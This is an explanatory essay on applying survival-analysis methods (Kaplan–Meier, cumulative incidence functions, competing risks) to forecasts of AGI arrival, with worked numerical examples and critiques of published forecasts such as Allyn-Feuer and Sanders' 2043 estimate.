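# Cumulative incidence functions and naive survival curves in forecasts of AGI arrival

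## How survival curves treat events that end the wait for AGI

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, also concern the time until an event. They give the probability that AGI will have arrived by a certain year, such as 2030, 2043 or 2100. Plotted for every year, these probabilities form a curve that rises over time.

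Another event could happen first and prevent AGI. If humanity dies out in 2035, nobody builds AGI in 2036, and a forecaster has to decide how to count such futures. The most common method in survival analysis treats them the same as futures in which the observer stopped looking. The resulting curve overestimates the probability that AGI arrives.

AGI has no agreed definition, so forecasters choose their own milestones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use a demanding one, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI. The statistics work the same way for both,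 but a more demanding milestone takes longer to reach, which leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen first.

### Survival and hazard

Let T be the number of years until AGI arrives. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, meaning that the world is still waiting for AGI at time t. The name comes from medicine, and "survival" here means only that the wait continues. If nothing else can end the wait, the probability that AGI has arrived by time t is 1 − S(t).

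The hazard, written λ(t), is the rate at which the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Over a short interval, the hazard times the length of the interval is approximately the probability that AGI arrives in that interval, among futures still without it at the start. Each interval therefore removes a small fraction of the futures that remain, and multiplying all those fractions together gives

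S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

Suppose the hazard is a constant 5% a year. Over 20 years it adds up to 1, so S(20) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, and the chance of arrival by then is about 63%. This is lower than the 100% total of the yearly rates because the 5% in year 15, for example, applies only to futures that have reached that year without AGI. The hazard can also vary over time. It rises when research speeds up and falls when funding runs out.

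### The Kaplan–Meier estimator and what censoring assumes

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to estimate S(t) from data, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the hazard. It breaks the whole period into steps, works out the share of cases that got through each step, and multiplies the shares. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, illustrate it with 100 breast cancer patients, of whom five die at the end of the first year and ten more in the second. So 95 of 100 get through the first step and 85 of 95 through the second:

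0.95 × 0.895 = 0.85.

Counting the 85 survivors would give the same answer here, but the product is useful when some patients are lost to follow-up. Suppose that 15 of the 95 move abroad after the first year, and that eight of the remaining 80 die in the second. The second factor becomes 72/80, or 0.90, and the estimate becomes 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The 15 emigrants count in the first year, while they were under observation, and then leave the denominator. In general, each time an event occurs, the estimator multiplies the running estimate by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of events at that moment and n is the number of cases still under observation and event-free just before it.

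Statisticians call the emigrants censored because observation of them ended while the event could still happen later. According to Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2006), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, the estimator assumes that after censoring, these patients have the same hazard as the patients who stay. *Healthy Live Births Should be Considered as Competing Events* (2024) describes the same method as filling in the missing patients' later events from the pattern among patients still under observation. In the example, 10% of those who stayed died in the second year, so the 15 emigrants contribute an imputed 1.5 deaths. With the 13 observed deaths, the total is 14.5 out of 100, which equals 1 − 0.855.

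When a study stops on a fixed date, the date has nothing to do with anybody's health, and Putter and colleagues regard this assumption as generally safe. It is less safe when patients choose to leave. If they quit because they feel fine, the estimate treats them as having the same risk as the sicker patients who remain, so it comes out too high. If they leave because they have become too ill to attend, it comes out too low.

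### A dead patient and a missing one

When the event is relapse instead of death, doctors want to know how likely a cancer is to come back within some number of years, but some patients will die before it does. The usual data format for a Kaplan–Meier analysis records only a time and whether the event was observed, so a patient who died without a relapse is entered as "no relapse when last seen", the same as a patient who moved to another city.

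The patient who moved may still relapse under another doctor's care, but the patient who died has a relapse hazard of zero from that day on. If the analyst censors both, the estimator treats them as if they would relapse at the same rate as the patients still being followed.

*Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) illustrates the error with a toy cohort of 100 patients. First 40 die without a relapse, then 30 relapse, and the remaining 30 are alive and relapse-free when the study ends at six years. The share who relapsed is 30%. Kaplan–Meier removes the 40 dead patients from the denominator and counts 30 relapses among the other 60, which gives a relapse risk of 50%. The extra 20 percentage points appear because the method in effect treats half of the dead patients as relapsing, the same share as among the other 60.

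The same thing happens with real patients. Mirian, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *The importance of considering competing risks in recurrence analysis of intracranial meningioma*, examined records of a brain tumour that mostly affects older people. For patients in their seventies with the most aggressive grade, the estimated ten-year risk of recurrence was 80.1% using Kaplan–Meier and 63.1% using a method that accounts for deaths.

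The 80.1% figure is wrong as an estimate of how many such patients will see their tumour return. One can still defend it as an estimate of how many would have had a recurrence if nobody could die first, but Mirian and colleagues call that population of patients "hypothetical and irrelevant". Even someone who does care about it needs the same-rate assumption, which nobody can check here. Columbia Public Health's *Competing Risk Analysis* illustrates why with two causes of death, since nobody can find out whether a patient who died of a heart attack would otherwise have died of breast cancer. Putter and colleagues report a more general result, which they credit to Tsiatis. However strongly the times of the two events depend on each other, there is always a model in which they are independent that would produce the same observable data.

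The same approach applies to AGI, but because there is only one Earth, the "patients" are possible futures, either runs of a simulation or scenarios a forecaster weighs up informally. AGI arrival takes the place of relapse, and death is replaced by a preventing event, after which AGI can never arrive, such as extinction. (The statistical literature says "competing event" or "competing risk".) Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 of 100 simulated futures end in extinction, 30 then reach AGI and 30 are still waiting when the simulation stops. AGI arrived in 30% of the futures, but one minus Kaplan–Meier gives 50% if the extinctions are counted as censoring. The curve calculated this way is often called the naive curve. Using it here amounts to assuming that half of the extinct civilisations went on to build AGI.

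There is also some reason to doubt the same-rate assumption for AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect higher risks of war and engineered pandemics in a world on track to transformative AGI, since rival powers may attack and AI may speed up dangerous biology. If that also holds for catastrophes bad enough to end humanity, the futures that extinction removes were closer to AGI than the ones that remain. The naive curve would then underestimate the chance of AGI if extinction were ruled out, while still overestimating the chance that AGI will actually arrive.

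### A closing date, an extinction and a war

Three things that can interrupt a wait for AGI look similar from a distance, and they call for three different treatments.

The observation can simply stop. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, closes on 24 December 2199. The Metaculus forecasters' current estimate is April 2030, so most of them evidently expect an answer long before then. But a copy of the page from early 2025 shows 1.7% of the probability lying beyond the closing date. AGI could still come in 2210, and the closing of a web page would have done nothing to stop it. This is censoring in the proper sense, and the same goes for a simulation that runs to 2100 and halts. (The 1.7% is a slightly awkward number, though. Someone who expects AGI in 2210 and someone who expects extinction in 2050 have the same box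 to put their probability in.)

Humanity can die out, in which case the hazard of AGI drops to zero and stays there.

A war can set the field back by ten years if it wrecks chip factories and scatters research teams. This delay lowers the hazard for a while but does not end the wait for AGI. A delay can also be deliberate. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends, superintelligence still arrives, but the US and Chinese governments act to push it back from 2030 to 2040.

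The constant 5% hazard from earlier shows how much these differ. The example assumes that each interruption happens in year 5 and that the war stops all progress towards AGI for exactly ten years.

| What happens in year 5 | AGI by year 5 | AGI by year 20 | AGI by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question closes | 22% | 63% | 78% |
| A war halts progress until year 15 | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 22% | 22% | 22% |

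In the first row, the curve continues as before, but nobody is there to record it. In the second, it stays flat for ten years and then resumes, reaching every later value a decade late, while in the third it becomes permanently flat.

When a war breaks out in a simulation run, the modeller should therefore continue the run at a lower hazard rather than end it and mark it as censored. Censoring would treat the runs at war as if they had the same hazard as the peaceful ones, so the estimated chance of AGI would be too high. The same error occurs when sick patients are used to represent the healthy ones who quit.

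The medical literature uses the term "competing risk" more loosely. Satagopan and colleagues count any event that rules out the main event or merely changes its probability, and their example of the latter is preventive surgery that greatly reduces the chance of ovarian cancer. A ten-year war would qualify by that standard. The narrower meaning is more useful for AGI, because a war that postpones AGI to 2045 and an extinction that rules it out have very different consequences for any forecast that runs past 2045.

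Whether an event counts as delaying AGI or preventing it can depend on the forecast's horizon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat wars, pandemics and depressions as serious obstacles to transformative AGI by 2043. For 2100, they point out that any of these could halt development for decades and still leave time to finish. To prevent AGI by then, a disaster would have to leave a "durable inability" to build it, or a lasting lack of interest in it. A collapse that takes 300 years to recover from is strictly speaking a delay, but the probability of AGI by 2100 is the same after such a collapse as after extinction.

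### Three numbers a forecaster might report

When a forecast allows for preventing events, "the probability of AGI by 2100" can mean three things. The actual chance of arrival, which statisticians call the cumulative incidence function, is the probability that AGI arrives by that date, allowing for the possibility that a preventing event comes first. The conditional probability of arrival is the probability that AGI arrives by that date among only the futures in which no preventing event comes first. The net probability is the probability that AGI would arrive by that date if preventing events could not happen.

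The definitions are not in dispute, but people can reasonably disagree about which of the three a forecaster should report, and it is easy to publish a forecast without having decided. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge a similar problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had not been very clear about whether they were forecasting when AI milestones would actually appear, or when they would appear if everything went as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming the opposite. They now forecast the "technically feasible" version because they consider it more informative than guessing how much slowdown there will be. The slowdowns they have in mind, such as government intervention, are delays, so this choice does not by itself settle how their curve should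 treat a future in which humanity dies out first.

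## The case for reporting the chance that AGI actually arrives

A forecaster who reports the actual chance of arrival has to keep track of two hazards. One is the hazard of AGI, λ₁(t), and the other is the hazard of a preventing event, λ₂(t). Both apply only to futures where neither event has happened yet, and statisticians call them cause-specific hazards. A future goes on waiting until one of the two events ends the wait, so the chance that it is still waiting at time u depends on the sum of the hazards:

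S(u) = exp(−∫₀ᵘ [λ₁(s) + λ₂(s)] ds).

For AGI to arrive at about time u, the world has to reach u with neither event behind it, which has probability S(u). AGI then has to arrive in the short interval that follows, which has probability λ₁(u) du. Adding up these products for every moment until t gives the cumulative incidence function:

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ₁(u) S(u) du.

The same integral with λ₂ in place of λ₁ gives F₂(t), the probability that a preventing event has come first. By any date, either AGI has come first, a preventing event has come first, or the world is still waiting, so F₁(t) + F₂(t) + S(t) = 1. (A forecaster who has a batch of simulation runs instead of known hazards can get F₁ from the Aalen–Johansen estimator.)

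The naive curve, 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ₁(s) ds), depends on the AGI hazard λ₁ but not on the extinction hazard λ₂. For a given λ₁, it is therefore the same whether the yearly risk of extinction is zero or 50%.

Take a constant AGI hazard of 1% a year and a constant preventing hazard of 0.2% a year. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not a forecast. The integral then becomes

F₁(t) = (0.01/0.012) × (1 − exp(−0.012t)).

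The second factor is the chance that either event has happened by time t. The first factor, five sixths, is the share of those cases in which the event was AGI, because the AGI hazard is five times the other hazard. By year 100, the chance that either event has happened is 69.9%. The chance that AGI has arrived is five sixths of that, or 58.2%, compared with 63.2% on the naive curve.

| Year | AGI came first | Preventing event came first | Still waiting | Naive curve for AGI |
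|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.8% | 3.6% | 78.7% | 18.1% |
| 50 | 37.6% | 7.5% | 54.9% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 58.2% | 11.6% | 30.1% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 75.8% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 86.5% |
| 500 | 83.1% | 16.6% | 0.2% | 99.3% |

### Why the naive curve is never lower

The naive curve is higher in every row, and a short proof shows that no choice of hazards can reverse the order. Write Λ₁(u) and Λ₂(u) for the two hazards added up from now until u. The naive curve can also take the form of an integral, which makes it easy to compare with F₁:

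Naive curve: ∫₀ᵗ λ₁(u) exp(−Λ₁(u)) du

Cumulative incidence: ∫₀ᵗ λ₁(u) exp(−Λ₁(u)) exp(−Λ₂(u)) du

The cumulative incidence differs from the naive curve only by the factor exp(−Λ₂(u)) inside the integral. Hazards cannot be negative, so this factor is at most 1 and the cumulative incidence is never higher than the naive curve. The two are equal only if preventing events have no chance of coming before AGI. The proof does not require the two events to be independent. The lecture notes *Competing risks* give the same inequality for estimates from patient data.

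The meaning of the gap does depend on independence. Simulating 10,000 futures with the hazards above can show this. Each simulation draws a date for AGI, separately draws a date for a preventing event, and keeps the earlier one. Carstensen (2018), in *Analysis of multistate data with realistic rate models and multiple time scales*, recommends this procedure for patients who can pass through several stages of disease, where he calls the exact calculation "a nightmare".

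On average, 6,321 of the 10,000 futures have an AGI date within the first 100 years. In 5,823 of them it is the earlier of the two dates, so AGI arrives. In the other 498, humanity has already lost its chance. The naive curve counts all 6,321 and the cumulative incidence function counts 5,823. If T₁ and T₂ are the two dates, and they are independent, then

naive curve − F₁(t) = P(T₂ < T₁ ≤ t).

The gap is therefore the probability that AGI would have come by t but a preventing event came first. In the simulation, a preventing event comes first in 1,165 futures within the first century. The naive curve in effect counts 498 of these as futures where AGI arrived and the other 667 as futures where it could still arrive.

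If the dates depend on each other, the naive curve no longer gives the chance that AGI would arrive if nothing prevented it, so the gap no longer has this meaning.

### Where an extinct future's share goes

Efron's 1967 description of the Kaplan–Meier estimator makes the error easier to see. Each case starts with an equal share of the total probability. When a case has the event, the curve rises by that case's share. When a case is censored, its share is split equally among the cases still under observation, whose events can only come later. Efron called this redistribution to the right, because later times lie further right on a graph.

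Suppose a forecaster simulates five futures. AGI arrives in three of them, in 2040, 2060 and 2080. Humanity dies out in the other two, in 2050 and 2070. Each future starts with 20% of the probability.

| Year | What happens in one of the futures | Naive curve | Futures that have reached AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | AGI arrives | 20% | 20% |
| 2050 | Extinction | 20% | 20% |
| 2060 | AGI arrives | 46.7% | 40% |
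| 2070 | Extinction | 46.7% | 40% |
| 2080 | AGI arrives | 100% | 60% |

In 2050 the extinct future's 20% is split equally among the three that remain, so each now has 26.7%. One of these reaches AGI in 2060, and the curve rises by 26.7 points instead of 20. Another goes extinct in 2070, and its 26.7%, including the share it received in 2050, passes to the last future, which then has 53.3%. When that future reaches AGI, the curve rises to 100%, even though two of the five futures never reach AGI.

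When a patient has moved abroad, passing their share on to the patients still being followed is a sensible guess. Efron also showed that the estimator is "self-consistent", meaning that using the finished curve to fill in the missing events and then recounting gives the same curve. But if humanity goes extinct before AGI arrives, there is no missing event to fill in.

The remedy is to give the extinct future an arrival date of "never", so that it keeps its share. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* describes this approach for hospital patients, some of whom die before discharge. If the analyst gives patients who die an infinite discharge time, which in practice means keeping them in the denominator until the end of the study, the Kaplan–Meier method reproduces the cumulative incidence. In the example with five futures, it gives 20%, then 40%, then 60%.

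### Why the curve levels off

With an annual hazard of 1% for AGI and 0.2% for events that rule it out, the naive curve tends to 100% and the cumulative incidence function tends to 83.3%. The AGI hazard stays constant but applies to fewer and fewer futures, since only 30% have had neither event by year 100 and 0.2% by year 500. In the other 16.7% of futures, AGI is ruled out before it can arrive, so it never does, however long the forecast runs.

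The naive method gives stranger results when a forecaster applies it to both events. By year 500 the naive probability of AGI is 99.3%, and the naive probability of a preventing event, with AGI arrivals treated as censored, is 63.2%. These add up to about 163%, although only one of the two events can come first. A forecaster can defend each figure as the probability in an imaginary world where the other event is impossible, but the two figures cannot both describe the same world.

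Forecasters often sum up their views with a median, the date by which the probability of arrival reaches 50%. In the example, the median is 76 years away, compared with 69 on the naive curve. But a curve that levels off may never reach 50%. If the preventing hazard were 1.5% a year and the AGI hazard still 1%, AGI would come first in only 40% of futures, so there would be no median arrival date. The naive curve would still give 69 years. A missing median is the correct result for someone who thinks that AGI will probably never arrive. The mean wait is infinite if there is any chance, however small, that AGI never arrives.

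By year 100, the chance that AGI has not arrived is about 42%. This consists of 12 percentage points for futures in which it can no longer arrive and 30 for futures in which it still could. As Satagopan and colleagues point out, one minus the cumulative incidence is not the probability of surviving every event, because it includes patients who died of something else. A reader who takes the 42% as the chance of a world with humans and no AGI has therefore misread the forecast.

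The chance that AGI arrives by a given year depends on the hazard of events that would prevent it as well as on the hazard of AGI itself. If AGI were the only possible event, a hazard of 1% a year would always mean a 63.2% chance of AGI by year 100. The same 1% means 58.2% if the preventing hazard is 0.2% a year, 43.2% if it is 1%, and 16.6% if it is 5%. Andersen, Geskus and de Witte, in an introduction for epidemiologists, describe the loss of the one-to-one link between rate and risk as the key feature of competing risks. A treaty that halved the risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1% a year would raise the chance of AGI by year 100 from 58.2% to 60.6%, without speeding up AI research.

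### Three tests for a meaningful number

The mathematics above doesn't determine which number to report. The naive curve is a legitimate function of the AGI hazard, and someone might want to know it. The best argument for F₁ comes from medical statistics and concerns which numbers are meaningful in practice.

Andersen and Keiding (2012) note in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models* that some of the many quantities statisticians can calculate from hazards are mathematically well defined but not meaningful in practice. They propose three principles for identifying the meaningful ones: do not condition on the future, do not count the dead as still at risk, and stick to this world. Carstensen, who works on diabetes data in Denmark, calls these principles "the dogma", though he considers only the first indisputable.

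An analyst conditions on the future by using later events to decide how to treat earlier ones. Carstensen's example is a study of patients who start insulin. If the analyst counts all their years in the insulin group, including those before they started, the group gains time in which its members could not have died, since they lived to take the drug. The death rate on insulin then comes out too low. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* warns of a similar error when researchers analyse a disease by age but have not followed all the patients from birth. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* finds "a serious conceptual flaw" in leaving out the patients who died, because an estimate for day 5 then depends on who will die on day 20.

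A forecaster can easily make this mistake with AGI by simulating futures until 2200, deleting every run that ends in extinction, and reporting the share of the rest that had AGI by 2050. That share depends on extinctions in the 2100s, and it leaves out any run in which AGI arrived in 2045 and humanity died out afterwards. Dropping the futures where AGI never comes also distorts the dates. With annual hazards of 1% for AGI and 0.2% for extinction, the median wait among futures that eventually get AGI is 58 years, which is shorter than both the actual median of 76 and the naive estimate of 69. It is shorter because the later AGI would arrive, the more likely extinction is to happen first and remove that future from the group. F₁(t) avoids these problems because it depends only on the hazards up to time t.

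F₁ satisfies the rule against treating the dead as still at risk. Extinct futures stay in the total used to calculate the 58.2%, but they leave the group that could still get AGI, because the formula multiplies the AGI hazard by S(u), the share of futures in which neither event has happened yet. Carstensen calls the rule disputable because some statisticians work with a different rate, the subdistribution hazard, which keeps the dead in the group at risk. He says this "sounds crazy" but has a reason, since a cumulative risk has to refer back to everyone who was there at the start. That dispute is about a rate one can derive from F₁, so it doesn't affect whether F₁ satisfies the rule.

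The naive curve is harder to defend because it removes extinct futures from the denominator, as the rule requires, but then assumes they could still reach AGI.

The naive curve clearly fails to stick to this world. Carstensen writes that the medical equivalent would be the probability of survival if every other cause of death were absent and the death rate from the remaining cause stayed the same. He calls it "not a proper probability" and would not let anyone label it one. This goes slightly too far, since under independence it is a valid probability in an imaginary world. But that world is odd when the subject is AGI. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would have to be unable to end humanity, while AI research carried on at exactly the pace it has in a world where they can. F₁ is the probability of an event in the actual world. By 2100, AGI will either have arrived or not, even in futures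 where humanity has died out.

Andersen and Keiding offer their principles as criteria for practical interpretation, so a number can fail one of them and still be mathematically correct. A researcher who wants to know how hard AGI is to build may have good reason to consider a hypothetical world in which no competing event can prevent it. But someone who asks whether there will be AGI within 100 years needs the chance that it actually arrives, which is 58.2% in the example, rather than the 63.2% that applies in the hypothetical world.

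### A 2043 forecast that counted derailments

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put interruptions into their forecast explicitly. They listed ten things that would have to go right for transformative AGI by 2043, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone right. The first five concern technology and supply:

- algorithms for transformative AGI (60%)
- a way for AI to learn faster than humans (40%)
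- running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human (16%)
- cheap, good robots (60%)
- a massive increase in the production of chips and power (46%)

These multiply to about 1.1%. The other five require the project to avoid derailment by regulation (a 70% chance), delays that AI causes (90%), war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depressions (95%). These five multiply to 38%, which brings the final forecast down to 0.4%.

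F₁(t) equals the chance that AGI would come by t without interruption, times the chance that no interruption comes first, given that AGI would otherwise have come by t. This structure is close to that of the gap identity. The product is 63.2% × 92.1% = 58.2% in the constant-hazard example and 1.1% × 38% = 0.4% in the 2043 forecast. The events need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

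Most of the derailments are delays, though, rather than preventing events in the strict sense. The 70% for war is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, rather than the chance of peace until then, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect most wars not to cause such a delay. With a single fixed date, a long enough delay rules out arrival by that date just as extinction would, so the product is still a forecast of what will actually happen by 2043. The same product would not give the whole curve, because later dates leave time to recover from most delays. Their figure for 2100 is 41%.

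Critics objected that events can also speed AGI up, such as an international race, an investment boom, or an AI that is too expensive for general use but capable enough to supply the missing breakthroughs. One critic gave three such events a 5% chance each of bringing AGI by 2043 in a future that would otherwise miss that date, which raised the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the total would be about 3%. Small chances matter this much because, on the original estimates, about 99% of futures would otherwise miss 2043, and these events could change the outcome in any of them. Sanders accepted that including such events is very reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

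There is a reason to give rescues a lower probability than derailments, but it hardly justifies leaving them out. If transformative AGI by 2043 is only just possible, then in most futures where it arrives by that date, it arrives only shortly before, and a two-year delay would make it late. In the other futures it may arrive decades after 2043, so a much larger speed-up would be needed for it to arrive in time.

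The objection does not count against F₁. The AGI hazard in its formula, λ₁, is an average over all futures in which neither AGI nor a competing event has happened yet. Some of those futures include a race or a boom, so λ₁ already accounts for events that speed AGI up. The error arises when a forecast starts from a world in which nothing dramatic happens and then multiplies by the chances of avoiding setbacks, without also adjusting for events that speed AGI up.

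Critics also doubted the 70% for war. Taiwan would probably matter less than it does today if chip production had already grown enormously, and Sanders conceded that the estimate might rely too heavily on where factories are now. But even if all five chances of avoiding derailment were set to 100%, the forecast would still be only 1.1%.

The forecast of "less than 1%" already looks much too low, although nobody can score it until 2043. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Lifland and colleagues now expect their Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at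 about twice its historical rate. An AI that replaces researchers is less capable than one that does nearly all valuable work cheaply, including work that requires robots. But it would speed up work on several of the other steps, with 16 years left until 2043.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and superforecasters gave a later median date, 2050, in a survey that ended in May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost, which is an easier target than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. A median of 2050 for the easier target is compatible with a fairly low probability of reaching the harder one by 2043, though probably not with a probability below 1%.

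The 2027 date, like the previous update from Lifland and colleagues, does not account for deliberate slowdowns, the kind of interruption that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance of derailing transformative AGI.

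## The case for conditioning on no catastrophe coming first

People who ask when AGI will arrive often add a condition. Scott Garrabrant gives a typical wording in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*: by what date does someone think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, conditional on no other form of civilisational collapse happening first? There are two good reasons to ask this question, although Garrabrant wants readers to cringe at it.

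One reason to add the condition is that people who know about chips and algorithms often know little about nuclear war. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suspects that most people keep their ideas about AGI and other disasters largely separate. Without the condition, some people will leave disasters out because they never thought of them, while others will carefully adjust for them, so their answers won't measure the same thing. Adding the condition means everyone should leave disasters out.

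The other reason is that most plans only matter if humanity is still around. Suppose a student is deciding whether to train for a career that AGI would make obsolete by 2050. The choice hardly matters if humanity dies out before then, so the student can ignore those futures and ask how likely AGI is in the others. A researcher who works on keeping AGI under human control can also ignore the futures where AGI never arrives, because the work is useful only if it does. The researcher needs to know how much time there is before AGI in the futures that remain.

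The student and the researcher need different numbers, although both would describe theirs as the chance of AGI "given that no catastrophe comes first".

### Never prevented, or not prevented yet

The researcher's number is the probability that AGI arrives by time t, given that nothing ever prevents it:

F₁(t) / F₁(∞).

The divisor F₁(∞) is the level at which the cumulative incidence function flattens out, which *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) explains is the probability that the event ever happens. Dividing by it therefore conditions on AGI arriving eventually. This is the same as conditioning on AGI never being prevented, unless it is possible that neither AGI nor a preventing event ever happens. In the earlier example, with yearly hazards of 1% for AGI and 0.2% for preventing events, F₁(∞) is 83.3% and F₁(100) is 58.2%, so the probability of AGI by year 100, given that it is never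 prevented, is 58.2/83.3, or 69.9%.

Gaynor, Feuer and colleagues (1993), in *On the use of cause-specific failure and conditional failure probabilities*, similarly split cancer patients' prospects into the chance of ever failing from a given cause and the timing among those who do. They warn that such estimates are difficult to extend beyond the period the data cover. This is a serious problem for AGI. If a simulation with the hazards above stops at year 100, AGI has arrived in 58% of the runs, and neither AGI nor a catastrophe has occurred in 30%. From those runs alone, F₁(∞) could be anything from 58% to 88%, so the never-prevented probability for year 50 could be anything from 43% to 65%.

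The student's number is the probability that AGI has arrived by time t, given that nothing has prevented it by then:

F₁(t) / (1 − F₂(t)).

By year 100, a preventing event has come first in 11.6% of futures, so this not-yet-prevented probability is 58.2/88.4, or 65.9%. It doesn't depend on anything that happens after year 100. In *Kaplan-Meier, marginal or conditional probability curves*, Pepe and Mori (1993) discuss such conditional probabilities as an alternative to Kaplan–Meier, which they think is often unsuitable when there are competing risks.

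The group of futures behind this number shrinks as t increases, which can make the curve misleading. A software manual by Allignol applies the method to 241 patients with a blood disorder, of whom 59 had the event under study and 130 died without it. Among patients aged 64 and over, the conditional probability is 36% after about 15 years and 100% after about 24. It reaches 100% because the last older patient still under observation died then, and the calculation excludes patients who died without the event, leaving only those who had it. In *Focus on an infrequently used quantity in the context of competing risks*, Cabarrou, Dalenc and colleagues (2018) find the conditional probability most useful when the competing risk is large, but say that readers need to interpret it together with the cumulative incidence.

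### Alice's four medians

Garrabrant's example is a forecaster called Alice. Ignoring other catastrophes, she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She also thinks that, without AGI, a nuclear war would be certain to wipe out humanity within the same 100 years, and would be equally likely at any time. The two dates are independent, and whichever event happens first prevents the other.

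Let x be the fraction of the century that has passed. For AGI to arrive at x, war must not have come yet, which has probability 1 − x. Adding up these chances from the start of the century gives

F₁ = x − x²/2.

F₂ is identical to F₁ because AGI and war are in the same position. By the end of the century, each has come first in half of all futures, so F₁(∞) = 1/2. Each of Alice's medians is the date when one of the probabilities reaches 50%.

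| What Alice is asked | Equation for the median | Median |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive, given that nothing ever prevents it? | 2x − x² = 1/2 | 29.3 years |
| By when is AGI 50% likely, given that nothing has prevented it by then? | (x − x²/2) / (1 − x + x²/2) = 1/2 | 42.3 years |
| When would AGI arrive if war were impossible? | x = 1/2 | 50 years |
| By when is there a 50% chance that AGI has actually arrived? | x − x²/2 = 1/2 | 100 years |

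Her beliefs are the same in every row, yet the answers range from 29 years to 100. At 29.3 years, AGI has arrived in a quarter of all futures, which is half of the futures in which it ever does. At 42.3 years, a third of futures have AGI, a third have ended in war and a third have had neither, so AGI has arrived in half of the futures that have not ended in war. The actual chance of arrival reaches 50% only at the end of the century.

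Garrabrant gives Alice's conditional median as 33 years, but that is the conditional mean. Among the futures in which AGI comes first, the median arrival time is 29.3 years and the mean is 33.3. The error does not affect Garrabrant's point, which is that the condition changes the answer a great deal, while most people who use the condition have the 50-year figure in mind.

### Why the four curves always come in the same order

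Comparing the curves requires looking at the probabilities rather than the medians. Alice's two dates are independent, so her naive curve equals the net probability, which rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%.

| Year | Actual chance | Naive curve | Not yet prevented | Never prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 20% | 22% | 36% |
| 40 | 32% | 40% | 47% | 64% |
| 60 | 42% | 60% | 72% | 84% |
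| 80 | 48% | 80% | 92% | 96% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The values increase from left to right across the columns, and for any pair of hazards they would either increase or tie. The previous section proved part of this by showing that the actual chance is never higher than the naive curve.

To compare the naive curve with the not-yet-prevented probability, let S₁ = exp(−Λ₁) and S₂ = exp(−Λ₂), where Λ₁ and Λ₂ are again the hazards of AGI and of preventing events added up until t. The naive curve is 1 − S₁. The chance that the world is still waiting is S = S₁S₂, and lecture slides by Rodríguez point out that this holds without any assumption about how the events are related. Since F₁ = 1 − F₂ − S,

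F₁ / (1 − F₂) = 1 − S₁ × S₂ / (1 − F₂).

A naive curve for preventing events would be 1 − S₂, and by the same proof as for AGI, it is never lower than F₂. So S₂ is at most 1 − F₂, and S₂/(1 − F₂) is at most 1. The right-hand side is therefore at least 1 − S₁, the naive curve for AGI.

The two conditional probabilities have the same numerator, F₁(t), so the one with the smaller denominator is larger. F₁(∞) is at most 1 − F₂(∞), because AGI and a preventing event cannot both come first. And 1 − F₂(∞) is at most 1 − F₂(t), because the chance that AGI has been ruled out cannot fall over time. The never-prevented probability therefore has the smaller denominator and is the highest of the four.

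The net probability has no fixed place in this order, because it matches the naive curve only if the two events are independent. If war is most likely in futures where AGI is close, the net probability can exceed even the two conditional probabilities.

### A more dangerous world gets an earlier date

Conditioning favours early dates, strongly so in Alice's case. An AGI date in year 10 has a 90% chance of coming before the war, and a date in year 90 has a 10% chance. Among the futures in which AGI arrives, dates around year 10 are therefore nine times as common as dates around year 90, although she initially considered them equally likely.

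The effect grows with the hazard of events that would prevent AGI. In the next table, only that hazard changes, and the AGI hazard stays at 1% a year.

| Preventing hazard | Median if never prevented | Median if not yet prevented | Naive median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 58 years | 66 years | 69 years | 76 years |
| 1% a year | 35 years | 55 years | 69 years | none |
| 5% a year | 12 years | 32 years | 69 years | none |

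In the bottom row, AGI will probably never arrive, yet someone who conditions on nothing ever preventing it would report a median of 12 years. AI research moves no faster in that row than in the top one.

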